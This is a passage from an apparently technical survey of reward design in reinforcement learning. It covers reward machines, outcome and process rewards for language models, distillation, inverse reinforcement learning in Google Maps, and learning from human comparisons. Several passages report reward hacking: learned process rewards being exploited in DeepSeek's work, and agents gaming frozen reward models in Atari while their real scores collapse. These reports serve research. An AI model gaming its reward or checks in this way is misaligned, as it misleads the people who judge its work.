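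That comparison favours tiers, because the step penalty contains no information about the flags. A better comparison used the same tiers as potentials for shaping, and agents with the tiered reward still learned faster. The gap was huge at first, because with negative potentials the shaping formula gives the agent a positive reward for staying in the same tier. At a potential of −11.1, for example, each such step earns 0.9 × (−11.1) + 11.1 = 1.11. This removed the agent's incentive to try new actions. Raising the starting Q-values restored that incentive and narrowed the gap, but didn't close it.

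Agents trained with the tiered reward also learned fastest on three navigation tasks with image inputs, although results on one of them varied greatly between random seeds. Adding tiers generally sped up learning, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the extra information the tiers provide about the environment. But on the task with the most variable results, using more than five tiers slowed learning. The researchers had fitted all the rewards between −1 and 0, so the rewards for the better tiers were almost indistinguishable.

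### Reward machines

In most projects, the agent receives rewards without access to the code that computes them. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the learning algorithm access to that code. A reward machine is a small diagram of the stages of a task, with a set of states, rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward rule for each state. The designer also supplies a detector for the events.

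Their running example is an office robot that must deliver coffee without breaking any decorations:

1. The machine starts in state u₀, "no coffee yet". Nothing earns a reward here.
2. When the robot reaches the coffee machine, the reward machine moves to u₁, "has coffee".
3. When the robot reaches the office in u₁, it earns 1 and the run ends.
4. If the robot steps on a decoration in either state, the run ends with no reward.

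This structure lets the algorithm reuse experience. Suppose the robot enters the office before finding coffee. An ordinary algorithm records that the move earned nothing. With the reward machine, it can also calculate that the same move would have earned 1 if the robot had been carrying coffee, and it learns from both records. By the time the robot finds coffee, it has already learned something about getting to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). It turns each real step into one training example for each of the machine's states.

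Their other main method, HRM, learns a separate skill for each transition, such as "get coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses between the skills. HRM often learns faster at first but can settle on a worse policy. For example, the coffee skill learns to go to the nearest coffee machine even when another is closer to the office.

The baseline in these experiments had the same reward and could see the reward machine's current state, but its algorithm didn't use the machine's structure to generate extra examples or split up the task. The gain therefore comes from using information the designer had already written into the objective, which makes this a much cleaner test than most.

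Both methods beat the baseline in every experiment. In the office, over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned all four tasks optimally while the baseline lagged far behind. The gap was wider in a crafting game with longer sequences of subgoals, and narrower when the agent had only one task to learn. In a harder test, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah had to run back and forth between two points, earning a reward of 1,000 per lap. By the end of training, it completed about nine laps per run with CRM and six with HRM. After 30 million steps of training, over three days, the baseline still did no better than chance.

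They also designed a task to suit HRM, in which the runner had to pass a series of markers and earned the reward of 1,000 only at the last one. Imagining the runner at a different stage rarely produced a reward in this task, so there was little experience to reuse. HRM reached the last marker in under 90 steps. CRM took 120 in some runs and was unreliable.

The methods need fewer environment steps but more computing time per step, because CRM makes one update for each machine state while the baseline makes only one. Shaping potentials computed automatically from the machine helped Q-learning and CRM on the grids but not in the continuous tasks.

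### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

Language models trained on mathematics or code face the same problem as the agent on the chain. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, however long the reasoning before it. Verifiable rewards are typically outcome rewards, because a half-finished argument is hard to check automatically.

Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, describe how this works in a recent open model for software engineering. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, and training credits each one with its reward minus the average reward of the other 15:

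A_i = R_i − (average of R_j over the other responses)

If all 16 responses are right or all 16 are wrong, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With a pass-or-fail check and a success rate of p, the chance of this is p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶. It is almost zero at p = 0.5 but 85% at p = 0.01, so most of the computing time spent on very hard prompts produces no learning. Kojic and colleagues generate about 1.5 times as many responses as they need and discard groups with identical rewards. They also make some rewards less sparse. For example, the reward on their own coding tasks is the fraction of unit tests the code passes.

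They chose verifiable rewards over RLHF because the noise in a learned reward model could dominate training. This is an engineering rationale, not a measured comparison. Their system still used a language model to judge some free-form answers. The checks also didn't capture everything they wanted. In an early run, the version meant to answer directly started thinking aloud in its answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, its responses contained an average of 7.3 words such as "wait" and "hmm". With a penalty on correct answers containing such words, the average was 0.6.

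A process reward scores each intermediate step. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) defines a step's reward as the change it makes to the chance of reaching the right answer. To measure this change, a separate policy, called the prover, continues the solution from before and after the step, and its success rates are compared. Suppose the prover succeeds 20% of the time from the bare problem, then 50%, 10% and 60% after the first three steps, and the fourth step gives the right answer. The four rewards are 0.3, −0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, so training can penalise the second step even though the final answer was right.

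The rewards add up to 0.8, which is the final success rate of 1 minus the starting rate of 0.2. This scheme is undiscounted potential-based shaping, with the prover's success rate as the potential. If the success rates were exact, adding these rewards to the outcome reward wouldn't change which policy is best.

Measuring progress at every step would take a lot of computation, so *Rewarding Progress* trains a model to predict it. It claims that these predictions make reinforcement learning more sample-efficient and compute-efficient, and that they also speed up the search for solutions after training. The extra information comes from the prover's attempts to finish the solution, so a fair count of computing time has to include them. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight attempts after each step would take 80 extra attempts. Eight attempts per step would also give only a rough estimate of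 the success rate, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points when the true rate is 50%.

DeepSeek tried process rewards early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and gave up on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The team also concluded that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model takes extra work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. The team therefore used rule-based rewards for reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the team added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last stage, after the model's reasoning was well established.

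Measuring progress with a prover avoids having to judge whether each step is correct, but it doesn't remove the risk of reward hacking. Exact potentials cancel over a whole solution, but errors in a model's predictions of progress may not, and a policy could learn to write steps that the model overrates. This risk should grow with the length of training, so process rewards may look better in a short experiment than in a long one. DeepSeek's abandoned attempts to use process rewards are a reason for caution, but they don't show how a well-built process reward would compare with an outcome reward given the same total computing time.

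### A score for every token

On-policy distillation gives even denser feedback. A smaller model, the student, writes a response, and a stronger model, the teacher, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) at that point. The usual objective is to minimise

Σ_t [log π_student(y_t) − log π_teacher(y_t)]

averaged over the student's own responses, where y_t is the token at position t and both probabilities depend on the text before it. A token that the student finds much more likely than the teacher does counts against it. A response of 2,000 tokens therefore receives 2,000 scores, where a check of the final answer gives one. It is also useful on problems the student never solves, where pass-or-fail rewards would all be zero.

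Developers who use distillation claim that it takes far less computing time than reinforcement learning. Scoring an existing response takes fairly little computing time, because the teacher can process all the tokens in parallel, whereas the student has to write them one at a time. But training the teacher may have taken a lot. As an invented example, suppose that distillation takes 2,000 GPU hours and reinforcement learning would take 20,000 to bring the same student to the same level, so distillation saves 18,000. If the developer first had to train a teacher, and this took 147,000 GPU hours, as DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement-learning stage did, it would have to train nine students before the savings exceeded that amount. If a suitable teacher is already available, the developer saves nearly all of the 18,000 hours on the first student.

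Most of this gain comes from information the teacher adds, since it has already learned how to solve the problems. The objective also changes, because the student is rewarded for writing what the teacher would write, including the teacher's mistakes. A developer who wants the student to surpass the teacher therefore needs another reward as well.

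## Learning from demonstrations: inferring a reward against copying actions

People can often do a task more easily than they can write a reward for it. Behavioural cloning treats a record of them doing it as ordinary training data. Each state in the record is a question, and the demonstrator's action there is the right answer. Training adjusts the policy to minimise

−Σ log π(a | s)

over all recorded pairs of a state s and an action a, which penalises the policy for giving a low probability to what the demonstrator did. This needs neither a reward nor any environment steps. Language models learn from text in the same way, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

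Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is less direct than copying actions, because it first infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains the agent to maximize it. Its advocates claim that IRL should need fewer demonstrations, because the agent's mistakes don't compound, and that the inferred reward should still be useful after a change that makes a copied policy useless.

### From demonstrations to a reward

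Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer lists, with unknown weights w. For the thermostat, the features might be hours of comfort and hours of heating. A policy's return then depends only on μ(π), its average total of each feature:

return = w · μ(π)

Suppose the owner's days contain 16 hours of comfort and 6 of heating on average, and the agent's contain 15.5 and 6.2. If neither weight is larger than 1 in size, the two returns differ by at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, whatever the weights are. An agent that matches the owner's totals therefore does about as well as the owner, even if nobody ever finds out the true weights. The algorithm works in a loop:

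1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a new policy on those weights and measure its totals.
4. Stop if the margin is small. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Real demonstrators are inconsistent, and Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this into the model. They assumed that the probability of a run τ grows exponentially with its total reward,

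P(τ) ∝ exp(R_θ(τ))

and chose the reward parameters θ that make the demonstrations most likely. If three routes have total rewards of −10, −11 and −13, the model predicts that roughly 70%, 26% and 4% of drivers will take them. If 40% actually take the middle one, training raises the reward of its roads. With a weighted sum of features, each weight moves by the difference between the feature's total in the demonstrations and its total in the model's predictions, so training ends when the two match.

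Adversarial methods avoid solving a complete reinforcement learning problem after each change of reward, by updating the reward and the policy in turn, a little at a time. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), or GAIL, a classifier learns to distinguish the agent's steps from the demonstrator's, and the agent earns a reward for steps that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. Once the agent copies well, the classifier can only guess, so it doesn't leave behind a reward that anyone could reuse. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) addressed this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AIRL, gives the classifier a fixed form,

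D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

so that the learned function f can serve as a reward afterwards.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

IRL has no unique answer because many rewards can explain the same demonstrations. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Potential-based shaping can also change a reward in any number of ways without changing the best policy. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) note in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* that IRL methods therefore add constraints or regularisation to single out one reward. The maximum-entropy model, for example, rules out the all-zero reward unless the demonstrator behaves at random, but it can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

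One of the rewards that fit is just the copied policy in different notation. Take any policy π and define the reward as

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s)

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses agents that also earn a bonus for keeping their actions random, which is the usual set-up in modern IRL. Given a policy π copied from the demonstrations, a reward can be built from π alone that makes π the best policy for such an agent. This reward explains the demonstrations exactly as well as π does and contains no information about what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Inferring a reward can therefore improve on copying only if something limits which rewards the algorithm may choose.

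If a designer wants an agent to repeat the demonstrated behaviour in the same environment, it doesn't matter which reward the algorithm finds, but it does matter if the environment changes.

### Do a copier's errors compound?

The usual argument that copying wastes demonstrations has three premises:

1. In the states that the demonstrator visits, the copier chooses the wrong action on a fraction ε of steps.
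2. A wrong action can lead to a state that the demonstrations don't cover. The copier has had no training there, so in the worst case every later action is wrong too.
3. Each wrong step costs up to one point.

A slip at the start of a run of T steps can then cost T points, and there are T chances to slip, so the expected loss can be as large as T²ε. The loss would be only about Tε if the copier could also learn from corrections in the states it reaches itself, provided that a slip costs about one point to put right. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, T²ε is 100 points, the entire score, while Tε is 1 point. The T² figure is only an upper limit. If the copier slips with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers, the expected loss is

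Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ), for t from 1 to 100, ≈ 37

which is still 37 times as much.

The DAgger algorithm collects such corrections by letting the agent act and asking the demonstrator what they would have done in each state. This takes more of the demonstrator's time, and someone has to be available while the agent trains. IRL also addresses compounding errors, as Barnes and colleagues point out, but it needs no further help from the demonstrator. The agent practises in the environment, and the inferred reward scores the states the agent reaches.

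Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found a weakness in the argument against copying. Copiers with the same error rate can differ greatly in how many of their runs contain a mistake. If a run has 100 steps, a copier with an independent 0.01 chance of error at each step makes a mistake in 63% of its runs. A copier that is wrong at every step in 1% of runs and perfect in the rest has the same error rate. The expected loss is at most the value of a run times the chance that the run contains a mistake. If a run is worth 100 points, that limit is 63 points for the first copier and 1 point for the second.

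The T² bound combines the worst case for learning with the worst case for acting. Foster and colleagues prove that the two can't coincide when training uses the logarithmic loss given at the start of this section, as most modern systems do. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, they show that with probability 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

R is the most that a run can be worth, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the run, T, affects the bound only through R. If each step is worth up to one point, R equals T, so the bound on the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². With R = 100, a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 14,000/n, so about 14,000 demonstrations would guarantee a loss of at most one point. The bound probably predicts how the required number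 of demonstrations grows better than it predicts the number itself.

They also prove that no imitation method, even one that receives corrections, can improve on a loss proportional to T/n for every set of candidate policies. Having a demonstrator correct the agent during training may therefore not slow the growth of the loss as tasks get longer.

These results depend on conditions that real projects may not meet. The candidate policies must include the demonstrator's own and use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural-network policies do. If the demonstrator sometimes acts differently in the same state, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², although corrections don't remove this problem either. If no candidate can reproduce the demonstrator, the T²ε loss can return, at least for the simplest form of cloning, and more demonstrations won't remove it. This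 probably applies to a robot that copies a person who can see things its camera can't.

Foster and colleagues trained expert networks for a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, then trained copies with the same architecture. This met the paper's main condition by design, because each copy could in principle match its expert exactly. They varied the length of the runs and rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's score constant. The copies' losses barely changed with length on the walking task and fell slightly on BeamRider. The loss did increase with length in another task, where a model had to close brackets in the right order, which the researchers attribute to the more complex policy that longer sequences require. Compounding is therefore avoidable, but these experiments provide little evidence about robots that learn from people.

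### When IRL needs fewer demonstrations

Until recently, the proven guarantees for IRL were worse than those for cloning. IRL's error was only known to shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so guaranteeing a tenth of the error took a hundred times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the error shrinks as 1/n when the reward is a weighted sum of features, so ten times as many are enough.

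In the simplest case, where each action has a predictable result and the demonstrator fits the model, IRL with d reward features and cloning with a similar policy built from d features both have an error of order d/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that IRL is preferable, computing aside, when a simple reward explains the demonstrator but the policy is hard to write down directly. Cloning is preferable when the policy is simple but none of the candidate rewards produces it.

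By this rule, if a reward needs 10 weights and the policy needs 1,000, IRL should need about a hundredth as many demonstrations as copying actions. Navigation plausibly fits this case, because a few weights may capture a driver's preferences, while the right turn at each junction depends on the destination. Braking at a red light may be easier to learn by copying the action directly. The paper reports no experiments and calls for empirical work to see how the results carry over to practical problems.

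Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) may have another advantage when the true reward is among the candidate rewards. The agent then only has to match the demonstrator on features that could earn reward, and can ignore habits that don't affect those features, whereas behavioral cloning trains it to copy everything the demonstrator does.

IRL needs more environment steps and computing time to achieve these savings. Suppose a classic IRL algorithm revises its reward 100 times and trains a policy for a million steps after each revision. The 100 million steps would take about 28 hours in a simulator that runs 1,000 steps a second, but 116 days on a physical robot that runs ten. Adversarial methods need far fewer steps because they never train a policy to completion between revisions. Some newer algorithms also use the states in the demonstrations to reduce exploration. Cloning needs no environment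 steps, so a team with a slow robot and a patient demonstrator may do better to collect more demonstrations and use cloning.

### Google Maps

The largest practical test of IRL comes from route planning, where the environment is a map and practice takes only computing time. Barnes and colleagues inferred a reward for roads around the world from trips people took using Google Maps navigation. The road network had about 200 million states. The training set contained 110 million trips and the validation set 10 million. The average drive was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments.

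Each segment gets a reward of zero or less, which acts as a penalty, and the best route is the one with the smallest total penalty. The model computes a segment's reward from its predicted travel time and from properties such as distance, surface, speed limit and road type. In training, the algorithm compares the segments a person used on a real trip with those a traveller would use under the current reward. It then adjusts the reward to make the segments the person used more attractive and the others less so.

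The maximum-entropy method considers every possible route at this stage, which is slow on a large map. The researchers' algorithm, RHIP, considers all the options for the first H steps away from the real route and then assumes the traveller takes the best remaining path. With H = 10, it was slightly more accurate than the maximum-entropy method and trained 70% faster. The researchers also simplified the map, which made training another 2.7 times as fast, and gave each region its own reward model. The final worldwide model still took 1.4 GPU-years to train.

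They compared the inferred reward with two hand-written ones. One counted only travel time, and the other added penalties that engineers had tuned by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The score was the percentage of trips in which the suggested route exactly matched the one the traveller took.

| Exact matches | Driving, worldwide | Driving, test cities | Two-wheelers, test cities |
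|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.0% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Inferred reward | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The "16–24%" improvement in the paper's summary is the relative gain over the hand-tuned penalties, 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as scooters. The absolute gains are 6.8 and 10.8 percentage points. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), a post on Google's research blog, describes both gains as global, but the paper had no worldwide data for two-wheelers, so the 24.1% comes from the test cities. The penalties were also an easy baseline to beat for two-wheelers, because they had not improved exact matches for them.

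An exact match shows that the system predicted the traveller's route, but not that the trip was quicker, safer or more satisfying. The average overlap between suggested and actual routes rose much less than exact matches did, from 69.1% to 72.1% for driving worldwide, which suggests that many of the new matches replaced routes that had been nearly right. People using navigation presumably often followed the route Google Maps suggested, which may have favoured the existing system and made the gain look smaller than it was. The blog post reports "intuitive wins" in live A/B experiments, in which different users get different versions of the system, but gives no figures.

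The size of the reward model mattered more than the choice of IRL algorithm. In the test cities, the hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7% of drives, while RHIP matched 45.5% with a simple weighted sum and 46.3% with a small neural network. RHIP reached 49.2% with a separate adjustment for every road segment, which takes 360 million parameters, and 50.3% with the network and the adjustments together. The maximum-entropy method reached 50.1% with the same combination. The difference between the two algorithms just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), even with 360,000 validation trips.

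Much of the gain therefore came from learning about individual roads. In Nottingham, for example, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour down a narrow street. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers used the road regularly. IRL learned to route them through the gate. An engineer could correct one such error in minutes but couldn't search the whole world for them.

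The study is good evidence that a reward inferred from a huge supply of demonstrations can beat a carefully tuned one, but it leaves some of the claims for IRL untested. It didn't include behavioural cloning, so it can't show that inferring a reward works better than copying actions. IRL also didn't entirely replace the hand-written reward, because training started from the hand-tuned penalties. The paper doesn't report how much human work either approach took, though it mentions that several experts with at least five years' experience of curating routing data helped to clean the demonstrations. A company without millions of recorded trips would have to pay for demonstrations and would probably have to settle for a simpler reward model.

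### Does a reward transfer better than a policy?

Google Maps is also a good example of transfer, because the same reward works for any destination, whereas a policy would have to take the destination as an input. In the simplest case, where each is a table covering 200 million junctions with three exits each, the reward needs 600 million entries and the policy needs that many for each of the 200 million destinations. Using the reward also takes little compute, because Barnes and colleagues calculate it once for every segment, store the results and find each route with a fast search. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every route.

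The reward transferred much less well between regions, with accuracy dropping when the researchers tried each region's reward model in the others. They attribute the drop to local preferences. The adjustments for individual segments accounted for much of the improvement, but they can't transfer at all because each belongs to a single road. A richer reward model can therefore fit the demonstrations better but be less reusable.

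Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on changes to the environment itself. A reward that depends on the agent's actions can absorb facts about the environment in which it was learned. If turning left led to the goal during training, the algorithm may learn to reward turning left, and that reward is worse than useless after someone moves the wall. AIRL tries to separate the goal from such facts by splitting the learned function into

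f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can absorb the shaping and leave g as a reward for the states themselves.

In one experiment, the researchers learned a reward in a maze, moved the opening in its wall to the other side and trained a new agent on the learned reward. In the other, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, which had to find a new way of walking. With a reward that depended only on states, AIRL did almost as well as the true reward in the maze. On the robot, it did much worse than the true reward but far better than a policy transferred directly from the original environment. When the reward could also depend on actions, it failed to transfer in both tasks.

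The benefit therefore depends on a choice the designer makes before training, and that choice isn't always available. A heating bill, for example, depends on what the thermostat does as well as on the temperature. The comparison also favours the reward, because the agent trained with it practised in the new environment, while the transferred policy had to work immediately. It would be fairer to compare that agent with a policy given a few new demonstrations there. An inferred reward can also fail when someone uses it to train a new policy from scratch, even if the environment hasn't changed.

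Later theory explains when demonstrations are enough to recover a reward that transfers. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that demonstrations from one environment generally leave the reward ambiguous, but those from sufficiently different environments can determine it up to a constant. Suppose the thermostat's owner turns the heating on at five in the morning. They may like a warm house at five, or want it warm at seven and know that it heats up slowly. A month of records from the same house fits both explanations. If the owner moved to a house that warmed up in ten minutes, their new routine would show which was right.

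Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how to detect the ambiguity when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when the training loss is flat in the direction from one to the other. A designer who finds a flat direction knows the demonstrations can't determine that part of the reward, and can either collect more demonstrations in a different environment or set the weight by hand. For a team that plans to reuse a reward, ten demonstrations in each of ten environments are therefore likely to be more useful than a hundred in one.

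### Inferring rewards for language models

Developers of language models usually start from demonstrations. In supervised fine-tuning, they use behavioural cloning, training the model to reproduce example responses. Language models meet some of the conditions under which cloning should work well, since they use the same parameters for every token and are trained with the logarithmic loss. But the strongest guarantees from Foster and colleagues don't apply, because they assume a deterministic demonstrator and people write different answers to the same question.

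The actions also have predictable results, because writing a token just adds it to the text. In such environments, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the standard form of IRL is equivalent to choosing, from the policies that the candidate rewards can produce, the one that gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. If the candidate rewards are as flexible as the model's own log-probabilities, IRL produces the same model as fine-tuning. It can do better only if the rewards are restricted in a useful way, or if the method departs from the standard form.

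*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier et al., 2024) added an IRL term to the usual fine-tuning loss and reported better task performance and more varied responses than with fine-tuning alone. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai and Provilkov, 2025) used an adversarial method to teach reasoning. It trained a critic to pick out an expert's answer when given both the expert's and the model's, and trained the model to write answers that the critic couldn't tell from the expert's. The paper reported better results than supervised fine-tuning on number puzzles, mathematics problems and poetry.

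Part of that gain may come from practice. The expert answers don't include the reasoning behind them, so a model that copies them learns only what to conclude, whereas reinforcement learning lets it find reasoning that leads to similar answers. Practice also takes computing time, because the model must write many responses and the critic must read them. A developer choosing between the methods would want to know how well fine-tuning performs with the same number of GPU hours, or with that money spent on more demonstrations.

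## Learning from comparisons: how much human feedback is needed

People can often judge a behaviour that they can neither demonstrate nor write a reward function for. For example, a person who can't show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip can still watch two attempts and say which came closer. Preference-based learning turns such choices into an objective. The main thing it requires is people's time, so its practical value depends on how many comparisons a task needs and how good they have to be.

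### From choices to a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure that most later work follows:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and the algorithm cuts pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from the recordings.
2. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says they can't compare them.
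3. Supervised learning fits a reward model to all the choices so far.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the rewards that the model predicts, and the improved policy supplies new clips.

These steps run side by side until training ends. The third needs a rule that connects rewards to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. If R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards over clips A and B, then

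P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Chess ratings work in much the same way, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Suppose the reward model gives clip A a return of 5 and clip B a return of 3. The difference is 2, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. A difference of 1 would give 73%, and a difference of 5 would give 99%.

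Training minimises −log of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.13 and the model barely changes. If they pick B, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the rewards for what happens in B and lowers them for what happens in A.

People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one option is clearly better. If the predicted rewards differ by 10, one such mistake would produce a loss of 10 and could distort the whole model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the predicted chance of any answer at 5% or more and limits the loss from a mistake to about 3.

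Once fitted, the reward model can score millions of steps without a person reviewing them. The people in these experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

### Backflips and Atari games

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers gave this feedback themselves. These tasks had no score, so the researchers judged the results by watching videos.

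For tasks with a known score, Christiano and colleagues hid the score from the agent and used it only to measure performance. Contractors gave most of the human feedback, reading a one- or two-sentence description and then taking three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers also ran the method with simulated labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated labels, they performed slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, a form of shaping. Human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. They were more useful than simulated labels for training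 a four-legged robot to walk, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

Seven Atari games were harder, and the results with 5,500 human comparisons were mixed:

- In most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer.
- BeamRider and Pong matched or came close to training on the true reward with 3,300 simulated labels. Space Invaders and Breakout never did with simulated labels, although the agents improved a lot.
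- In Enduro, a racing game, human labels beat the true reward. The score depends on overtaking, which an agent rarely manages by chance, and people rewarded any progress towards it. A different learning algorithm, DQN, did about as well as the human labels using only the true reward.
- In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

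Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so it's hard to separate the effect of the labels from luck. The baseline was training on the game's own score. This baseline measures how much performance the method loses when nobody supplies a reward, but not whether 5,500 comparisons take less work than writing a reward.

Christiano and colleagues reported that about 5,000 comparisons took five hours and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further was already bringing diminishing returns. This conclusion holds when a comparison takes about four seconds and anyone can make it.

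People also have to provide labels throughout training. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. A project therefore needs somebody available while the agent trains, even if the labeling takes only a few hours in total.

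### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons carry little information. One choice between two clips gives at most one bit, so a person who makes one every four seconds supplies at most 900 bits an hour. Early in training, most of those choices are between two clips of an agent acting randomly. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) addressed both problems by starting from demonstrations. The agent first copied an expert game tester, then improved through comparisons, with up to 6,800 labels per game.

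With only about 1,000 comparisons, combining imitation with comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. With more feedback, the combination won in every game except Private Eye, where comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the researchers also generated labels that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's. Agents also outscored the human expert in Pong and Enduro, which a perfect copy of the expert couldn't do.

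Demonstrations helped most in games that require long exploration. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons they received. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons beat agents with 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one game played through, was enough for a significant improvement. In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse because the expert played poorly.

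Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. This is plausible because the BeamRider demonstrations contain 38,665 steps, or about 43 minutes of play, whereas 6,800 comparisons at four seconds each take over seven and a half hours. The saving would be smaller on tasks where experts are scarce or the controls are awkward.

Most of these experiments used simulated labels. The runs with human labels did about as well in most games and better in BeamRider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Contractors tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips where the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated a fruitless movement because the reward model scored it highly.

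Ibarz and colleagues also trained new agents on frozen reward models from successful runs. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited loopholes in the reward models, so their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed. In the original runs, annotators could mark down such behaviour as soon as it appeared. A finished reward model can therefore be hard to reuse, despite the hours spent on it.

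### Reducing the number of labels

Later methods were designed to learn more from each comparison. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two influential changes. First, before people compare any clips, the agent explores as many different situations as it can without a task. The first clips then show behaviour varied enough to be worth comparing, which mainly reduces the number of labels needed. Second, the algorithm keeps all its past experience and recalculates the rewards in it whenever the reward model changes, which mainly reduces the number of environment steps needed. Earlier versions discarded old experience because its rewards were out of date.

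Muslimani and Taylor (2024) proposed pre-training on recordings of poor behaviour without reward labels, another source of information that requires no extra human feedback. Such recordings are often easy to find, since every failed training run produces some.

Another approach is to choose more informative comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This method made performance worse on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than picking pairs at random. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, found that the method helped the PEBBLE algorithm train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The benefit probably depends on the task and the algorithm.

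The number of labels needed also depends on how much the reward model has to learn. When the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, a few hundred comparisons may be enough. The 2026 Lunar Lander study, for example, had eight weights and used 148 comparisons. A neural network that has to learn from pixels what matters in a game needs thousands of comparisons.

### Simulated and human labels

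Claims about label efficiency rely heavily on simulated labels, because collecting human labels for every variant of an algorithm is slow and expensive. Simulated labels come from a hand-written reward, usually a dense one, so they contain information about partial progress that somebody has already worked out. A low label count may therefore show only that an algorithm is good at recovering an existing reward.

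*B-Pref* tested how much this matters by making the simulated teachers imperfect. Some chose at random more often when the clips were close in quality, some made mistakes, and some gave most weight to the end of the clip. Others skipped pairs in which neither clip was good, or declared a tie when the two were similar. PEBBLE beat an updated version of Christiano's method on most of the four tasks, but both often did badly with teachers that gave wrong answers. Teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties didn't cause this problem, and on the four-legged robot they produced better results than teachers that always chose a winner. The researchers tuned every algorithm separately for each task, which a team can't easily do without a score to tune against.

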